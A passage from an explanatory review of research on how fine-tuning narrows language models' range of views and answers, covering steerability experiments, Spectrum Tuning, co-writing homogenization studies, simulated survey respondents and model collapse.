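They then tested three things on the unused questions. The default was the side the model chose when the prompt named no perspective. A question counted as steerable if the model chose each side when told to, and as recognised if the model could match a description of each side to its answer. The steering prompt described a principle and told the model to follow it without exception.

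The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 with SFT. The last row shows the effect of a repair, described below.

| Stage | Trained side by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The models' default shifted first, early in the first pass through the training questions. Steerability then fell to 27% after 48 training steps and below 1% by the end. The results were almost the same on the work and family questions, so the models had learned to favor a value in general and not just particular answers.

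Models with a narrow default sometimes remained steerable. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default shifted almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty, but steerability stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05). (Dierking and colleagues define β in the opposite direction, so their larger values mean a weaker penalty.) The high steerability under a strong penalty fits the narrowed-worlds claim if fine-tuning only changes how likely each context is, since a clear instruction restores the other view. The drop under a weak penalty suggests that training with a weaker penalty also changes the answers within a context.

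After SFT, Llama almost never picked the opposing answer from a list, but it could still argue for that view in its own words, though less firmly. A judge model rated these written answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 meant neutral. When Llama was told to take the side opposed to its training, its score fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 after. Training used only multiple-choice questions, so the damage may have been worst in that format.

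The free-text results also complicate the claim that stronger optimisation causes the loss. Under RLHF, steerability in free text fell with longer training but not with a weaker KL penalty. Models with the weakest penalty (β = 0.001) ended with a score of 5.38, compared with 4.31 for those with a β of 0.1.

Disagreement among raters offered little protection unless they were almost evenly split. At the weakest penalty, the default favored the trained side on 92% of questions when the preference data was unanimous, 93% when it was split 75-25, and 70% when it was split 55-45. The 75-25 split made little difference because the reward models scored the majority's answer higher on most questions and so passed on a nearly unanimous preference.

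### Failing to recognise the other view

Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognise which answer matched what the user wanted. Refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures.

To test the link, the researchers took the Llama models that had lost their steerability and trained them to match answers to descriptions of both sides. Although this training never told the models to adopt a side, their steerability rose to 95%. By default, they still favored the trained side on 90% of questions. In free text, instructions to take either side worked better than they had before any of the training.

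The repair was fast and worked on unfamiliar subjects, which suggests that one-sided training had left most of the relevant knowledge in place. But the recognition and steering prompts were worded alike, so the models may have learned something closer to steering than the labels imply. The repair also left an average of 13% of the free-text answers unusable, and 79% in one of the 12 models.

Recognition may not be the cause of steerability either. Before training, Llama was steerable on more questions than it recognised. Dierking and colleagues also repeated the experiment with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagreed. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition again repaired the loss, raising both measures to about 65%, even though recognition had not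 fallen.

These experiments used a deliberately one-sided training signal, whereas ordinary fine-tuning combines many aims. They show that fine-tuning can make a view hard to reach even with an explicit instruction, and that a small amount of further training can make it accessible again. Such a view has not been erased, but users who can only write prompts may be unable to reach it.

### Choosing how often each view appears

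Recognition training leaves the default narrow. To widen it, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximises the usual objective with one more penalty:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

Here $J$ is the average reward minus the ordinary KL penalty, $p_\pi$ is the distribution of perspectives in the model's answers, $q$ is the developer's target and $\lambda$ is the strength of the new penalty. If $p_R(s)$ is the share of perspective $s$ at the ordinary optimum, its new share is:

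$$p^*(s) \propto p_R(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\beta + \lambda}$$

Suppose ordinary training would produce a 99-1 split between two views and the target is 50-50. The optimum is about 91-9 if λ equals β, and about 61-39 if λ is nine times β.

The method changes only how often the model presents each perspective. Within each perspective, the answers keep the distribution that ordinary training would give them, so they remain as narrow as before. A model could present two perspectives equally often and still write the same essay every time it presents a given one.

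In practice, the method is looser than its formula. A judge model rates the stance of sampled answers, and training matches the target across all relevant questions combined. A model could therefore always defer to authority at work and always question it at school, as long as the totals matched the target.

Dierking and colleagues tried the method in two preliminary runs with a Llama 3 model, rewarding one side of one value and setting a target for another. The model moved towards the rewarded side. On the other value, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. In the second run, most of the improvement came from fewer neutral answers. Because the penalty λ was 100 times β, the formula would put the optimum close to the target, but the model moved only part of the way there. The results also depend on the judge that guided the training,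 and the researchers did not test whether the models became easier to steer.

### Learning a distribution from examples

Examples in a prompt can show a model what range of answers the user wants. Sorensen and colleagues use the term "in-context steerability" for a model's ability to adjust its probabilities to such new information. They distinguish it from using examples to draw out a skill the model already has, such as translation. Predicting how a particular person will answer the next survey question requires steerability, because the model can't know the person's views in advance.

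One study compared base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with the developers' fine-tuned versions. Across 76 comparisons on tasks that required steering, fine-tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The fine-tuned models could still learn from examples in general, but they had trouble when the examples called for an unusual distribution of answers.

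On many tasks, though, the models' best guesses changed less than their confidence. When Gemma 3 predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from their earlier answers, accuracy was 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the fine-tuned one. The average of $-\log p$ for the person's real answer rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability of that answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The fine-tuned model could still pick the most likely answer almost as well, but it gave far too little probability to the others.

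Spectrum Tuning trains a model to match distributions. Each training sequence is a task description followed by outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers or a set of poems, in random order. The training loss covers only the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. With each further example, it can narrow the distribution. The data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources.

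Sorensen and colleagues measured the range of models' answers on 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program could check. The table shows how many different valid answers the models produced in 100 attempts, averaged over the three families.

| Version | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Developer's fine-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
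| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, base models did worst because most of their output was invalid. Adding examples fixed this and revealed their variety. Examples also nearly doubled the fine-tuned models' range, so prompting recovered some of what was lost. But the fine-tuned models still produced fewer than half as many valid answers as base models given both a description and examples. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may give a model expectations too strong for examples to override. This would be consistent with a large shift in the odds the model assigns to different contexts, which a few examples could only partly reverse.

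Spectrum-tuned models also matched human response distributions and random draws at least as well as base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. When Sorensen and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.5 to 10, the method at its best setting still gave the largest number of different valid answers. However, the models did worse than ordinary fine-tuned ones on tests of general ability and often ignored requirements such as "in five words". In a human evaluation of open-ended requests, they produced more distinct usable answers than base models on one set of prompts but not on another.

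Most of these models started from base weights, so their success doesn't show that a fine-tuned model can regain its range. Sorensen and colleagues tested this in one variation by starting from the developers' fine-tuned weights. These models gave 33.4 different valid answers with a description alone and 45.2 with a description and examples, close to the results for models trained from base weights. On average, they also matched the target distributions as well as those models did.

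The training used about 39,000 sequences, far more than a prompt could hold, and may have taught the models some new content. It probably didn't supply most of the answers, because the models also improved on tasks from sources they had not trained on. More plausibly, the fine-tuned models had retained many valid answers and had to relearn how to spread probability over them. This is evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the range of short, checkable answers. It is weaker evidence about the range of voices and situations a base model can use in stories.

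## Effects on writers, users and simulated populations

Special prompts and further training can make a model's outputs more varied, but most people type a request into a finished chatbot and work from its reply. If many of them get similar suggestions, their work could become more alike even as each piece improves. Most experiments on this compare people who use a chatbot with people who have no help or another kind of help, so they measure how the finished chatbot affects people's work, but not how much of that effect comes from fine-tuning.

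### Essays written with a base or a fine-tuned model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. The writers wrote a third of them alone, a third with davinci, the GPT-3 base model, and a third with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had fine-tuned with RLHF. When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or reject.

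Writers used the two models about equally. They asked for suggestions roughly nine times per essay and accepted 70% of them, and the models wrote about a third of the text. Padmakumar and He had another language model reduce each essay to its key points and compared the points across essays on the same topic.

| Measure | Written alone | With base model | With fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
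| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with the fine-tuned model were significantly more alike than essays written with the base model or without a model, while using the base model made no significant difference. The increase was small, at 8% over writing alone. It came from the suggestions that writers accepted, and the phrases they typed themselves were no more repetitive than usual. The fine-tuned model's five suggestions were almost twice as similar to each other as the base model's (0.20 against 0.11).

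This is the most direct evidence linking fine-tuning to people's writing, because it rules out the possibility that people relied more on one model. However, as in janus's comparisons, the two models differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The statistical tests also treated the essays as independent, although each writer contributed about eight of them.

### Better stories and more ideas, but more alike

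A chatbot can improve individual work while making the work as a whole less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, others for up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to GPT-4.

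Readers rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness. The usefulness rating included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Writers who had scored poorly on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, and those who had scored best gained little.

The stories also became more similar. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's average similarity to the others by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser point out that the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of the range. This comparison is rough because the range depends on the two most extreme stories. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but readers as a whole get less variety.

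The comparison is between GPT-4 and no help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Any shared source of plots, such as one human author's notebook, might have had a similar effect.

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) compared ChatGPT with another shared source, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". The 33 people they analysed spent half their time with ChatGPT and half with the cards, all drawing from the same deck. The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun and imagining a world in such thick fog that only people's feet were visible.

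With ChatGPT, people produced about 15% more ideas, covering 27% more categories. But their ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas, at a distance of 0.24 instead of 0.28, a difference of about half a standard deviation ($d = 0.47$). The variety within each person's own list did not measurably change, so users can't notice the convergence by looking over their own ideas.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT gives different people similar finished ideas, while people who draw a card must each work out what it means. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The result was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.038$), and the number of ideas nobody else had thought of did not differ significantly between the two tools. The experiment also tested only one finished chatbot, so it doesn't establish whether a base model would have had the same effect.

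Most participants pasted the wording of the task straight into ChatGPT. Those who tried more inventive prompts, such as asking it to answer as an athlete, had ideas that were no less similar. With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Later evidence on co-writing

Later research confirms the effect but suggests it is modest on average. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small, statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* describes a review of the same size and reports an average effect of $d = 0.334$. If the scores follow bell curves, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more typical than a random piece of unassisted work about 59% of the time.

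The average combines tasks with different effects. de Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when the task limited what counted as a sensible idea, and a weaker one when almost any idea was acceptable. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cautions that existing experiments cover only a few combinations of models, tasks and users.

The effect seems to depend on how much of the creative work people hand over. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) measured how similar stories were in genre. Similarity was 0.532 for stories written without AI, and 0.527 and 0.533 in two groups where people still helped with ideas and outlines. It rose to about 0.59 when the AI took over more of that work. The contrast is greater when a model writes the whole text. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev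 found that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety of meaning to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

Varying the suggestions may reduce the loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots that a model wrote in the voices of ten different characters. It concludes that the loss may come from giving everyone the same set-up, not from a limit of the technology. This agrees with the evidence that fine-tuned models still contain answers they seldom give.

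Researchers disagree about whether the convergence lasts once people stop using the model. Padmakumar and He were fairly optimistic, because the text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. However, some studies in the meta-analysis gave people new creative tasks after they had used a model, and their work was still more alike. The researchers told PsyPost that this evidence was preliminary. The two results are compatible, since Padmakumar and He studied what people typed during a session, not what they wrote later.

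### Similar answers from different companies

Using several companies' chatbots would preserve variety only if their answers differed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected open-ended requests to which a model gives similar answers each time it is sampled, and to which different models also give similar answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett examined whether the similarity comes from one particular model or from language models in general, and Neuroscience News reports that they found it in Gemini, GPT and Llama models. Both groups studied finished models, so the similarity could come from fine-tuning or from pretraining on much the same text.

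Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the uniformity of models' answers comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning only reveals or strengthens it. They first gave 100 of Jiang and colleagues' requests to Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models at each stage of fine-tuning. For most requests, a model's answers to the same request already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 after SFT. DPO and RLVR raised this similarity only slightly, and nearly the same requests had the most uniform answers at every stage.

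They then asked three base models to complete metaphors such as "Time is". A plain prompt gave varied results, including comparisons of time to a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", the models tended to use a few familiar images. The table shows the most common image and its share of 100 attempts.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
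| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

These base models come from three developers, so the preferences they share can arise without fine-tuning. But their answers to the plain prompt vary, which shows that the preferences depend on context. Fine-tuning makes the helpful assistant the default context, so it can still be the reason users see these preferences. Jozdien similarly claims that fine-tuning changes which situations a model writes from.

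Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining data, and other recent collections of web text may contain chatbot answers, so a base model could learn the habits of earlier fine-tuned models. Fortier and colleagues also report that how often a metaphor appears in pretraining text does not by itself predict which metaphor a model prefers.

Researchers tested the role of fine-tuning by training the Llama base model on about 980 examples, then adding one metaphor for each topic. When the new example used the image the model already preferred, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. An example with the sixth most common image left its share between 1% and 12%, and a single implausible example, "Time is a sandwich", had no effect. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one.

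The results don't support so strong a conclusion, because repeating the implausible metaphor five to seven times was enough to teach it. Real fine-tuning datasets contain far more examples and could easily repeat an unusual idea that often. This may explain the many stories about Elias that Hamilton and Mimno found, since the name is rare in Olmo 3's pretraining text. Developers also train on the output of one another's models, which would spread such habits between companies. The preference for certain metaphors probably came from pretraining, and the preference for Elias from fine-tuning.

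### Trust in confident answers

People may accept a model's suggestions too readily because the suggestions are worded so confidently. Several of Anderson and colleagues' participants praised ChatGPT's accuracy, and one said that it "gave me the right answers", though the question of what would happen in a world of fog has no right answer. However, only one person copied a whole reply without changes, and many added ideas of their own.

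Suggestions can also affect opinions. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which a model built to favor one side of an argument influenced the opinions its users expressed in their essays. They also cite Bhat and colleagues, who found that suggested phrases could change the form and content of people's writing even when people disliked the suggestions. These experiments show that people can absorb a model's views, but they did not vary how confident the wording was or isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

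The harm from misplaced trust depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user $10, checking an answer costs $1, and checking always finds the mistake. Checking then saves money on average whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If a model claims 95% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time, a user who believes it will check none of them. In 100 answers, the 30 mistakes will cost $300, while checking every answer would have cost $100.

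Similarity between companies' models makes this worse, because asking another chatbot is an obvious way to check an answer. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and each picks at random from ten possible wrong answers when it is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time, the same as an answer from one model alone.

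### Models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person would, and repeat this for a whole sample. The answers need the right spread as well as the right average.

A 2023 paper by Santurkar and colleagues, cited by Padmakumar and He, found that models represented the views of some demographic groups better than others. Hamilton sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that each successive version of GPT-3 was less able to write as different kinds of author. Neither result isolates the effect of fine-tuning, since the models may have differed in other ways, and both studies used models that are now obsolete.

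Comparisons with base models give more direct evidence. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), cited by Fortier and colleagues, studied associations between words and colors and found less conceptual diversity in aligned models than in base models. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3's Think line and found the largest losses of variety on contested topics (78%) and popular misconceptions (79%). They attribute this to training on the output of only two other models. Opinion surveys often include questions like these, so a model with such losses would be a poor stand-in for the public.

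Simulated surveys can look accurate despite this. Skobelev and colleagues describe a study by Bisbee and colleagues (2024) in which synthetic answers matched overall statistics but not the variation between individuals or the relationships between variables. Xie and colleagues (2026) found the same reduced variation in 15 models across seven surveys. Neither study isolated the effect of fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on 1,000 survey records, which made its overall results more realistic on surveys it had not seen, consistent with the SFT experiments described earlier.

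Simulated survey answers can have an accurate average but vary too little, which can lead a researcher to recruit far too few people for a study. If people's answers on a five-point scale are spread evenly, their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.4. Simulated answers could have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5. A difference of 0.3 points between two groups would then look like 0.6 standard deviations instead of 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher relying on the simulation would recruit about 45 people per group but would need about 350.

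A model can also match the overall spread of answers in a population but get the differences between groups wrong. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people support a policy. If a model answers "yes" for every older person and "no" for every younger person, overall support will be 50%, which is correct if the groups are the same size, but the gap between them will be 100 points instead of 20. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models can similarly flatten identity groups by suppressing the differences among their members.

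### Model output as training data

Text written with models can become training data for later models. Skobelev and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that repeatedly training models on model-generated data removes the rare cases in the original distribution. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024) found that diversity fell with each round of fine-tuning on synthetic text, especially on creative tasks.

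When models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models, chance alone can remove rare answers, even without preference tuning. Suppose each model learns from 100 answers sampled from the previous model and copies their frequencies exactly. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, and once lost it can't return. On average, the probability that two answers differ falls by 1% per round, so it halves after 69 rounds. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 answers per round, halving would take about 6,900 rounds.

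Keeping some original data prevents most of this loss. If each of the 100 training answers has a 10% chance of coming from the original source instead of the previous model, the probability that two answers differ settles at about 95% of its original level. Rare answers can still disappear for a time, but the original source keeps reintroducing them.

Fine-tuned models are harder to protect from collapse because fine-tuning can narrow the distribution of answers systematically as well as by chance. Suppose each round of training on the model's own answers raises the odds between two answers to the power of 1.5. A 60-40 split becomes about 96-4 after five rounds, however large the sample. If half of the training answers in each round come from the original source instead, the split settles at about 75-25, which stops the collapse but doesn't restore the original balance.

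The source of the examples also matters. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, a single example had the most effect when it matched what the model already preferred. Text from similar models will contain many such examples. Developers can counter this by generating more varied data, as Zhang and colleagues did with their mathematics problems.

Human writing is the obvious source of original data, but it is becoming harder to identify. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, a model supplied about a third of the text in the co-written essays, though each had a human author. A developer who collected those essays as human writing would be collecting text that the fine-tuned model had made more similar.
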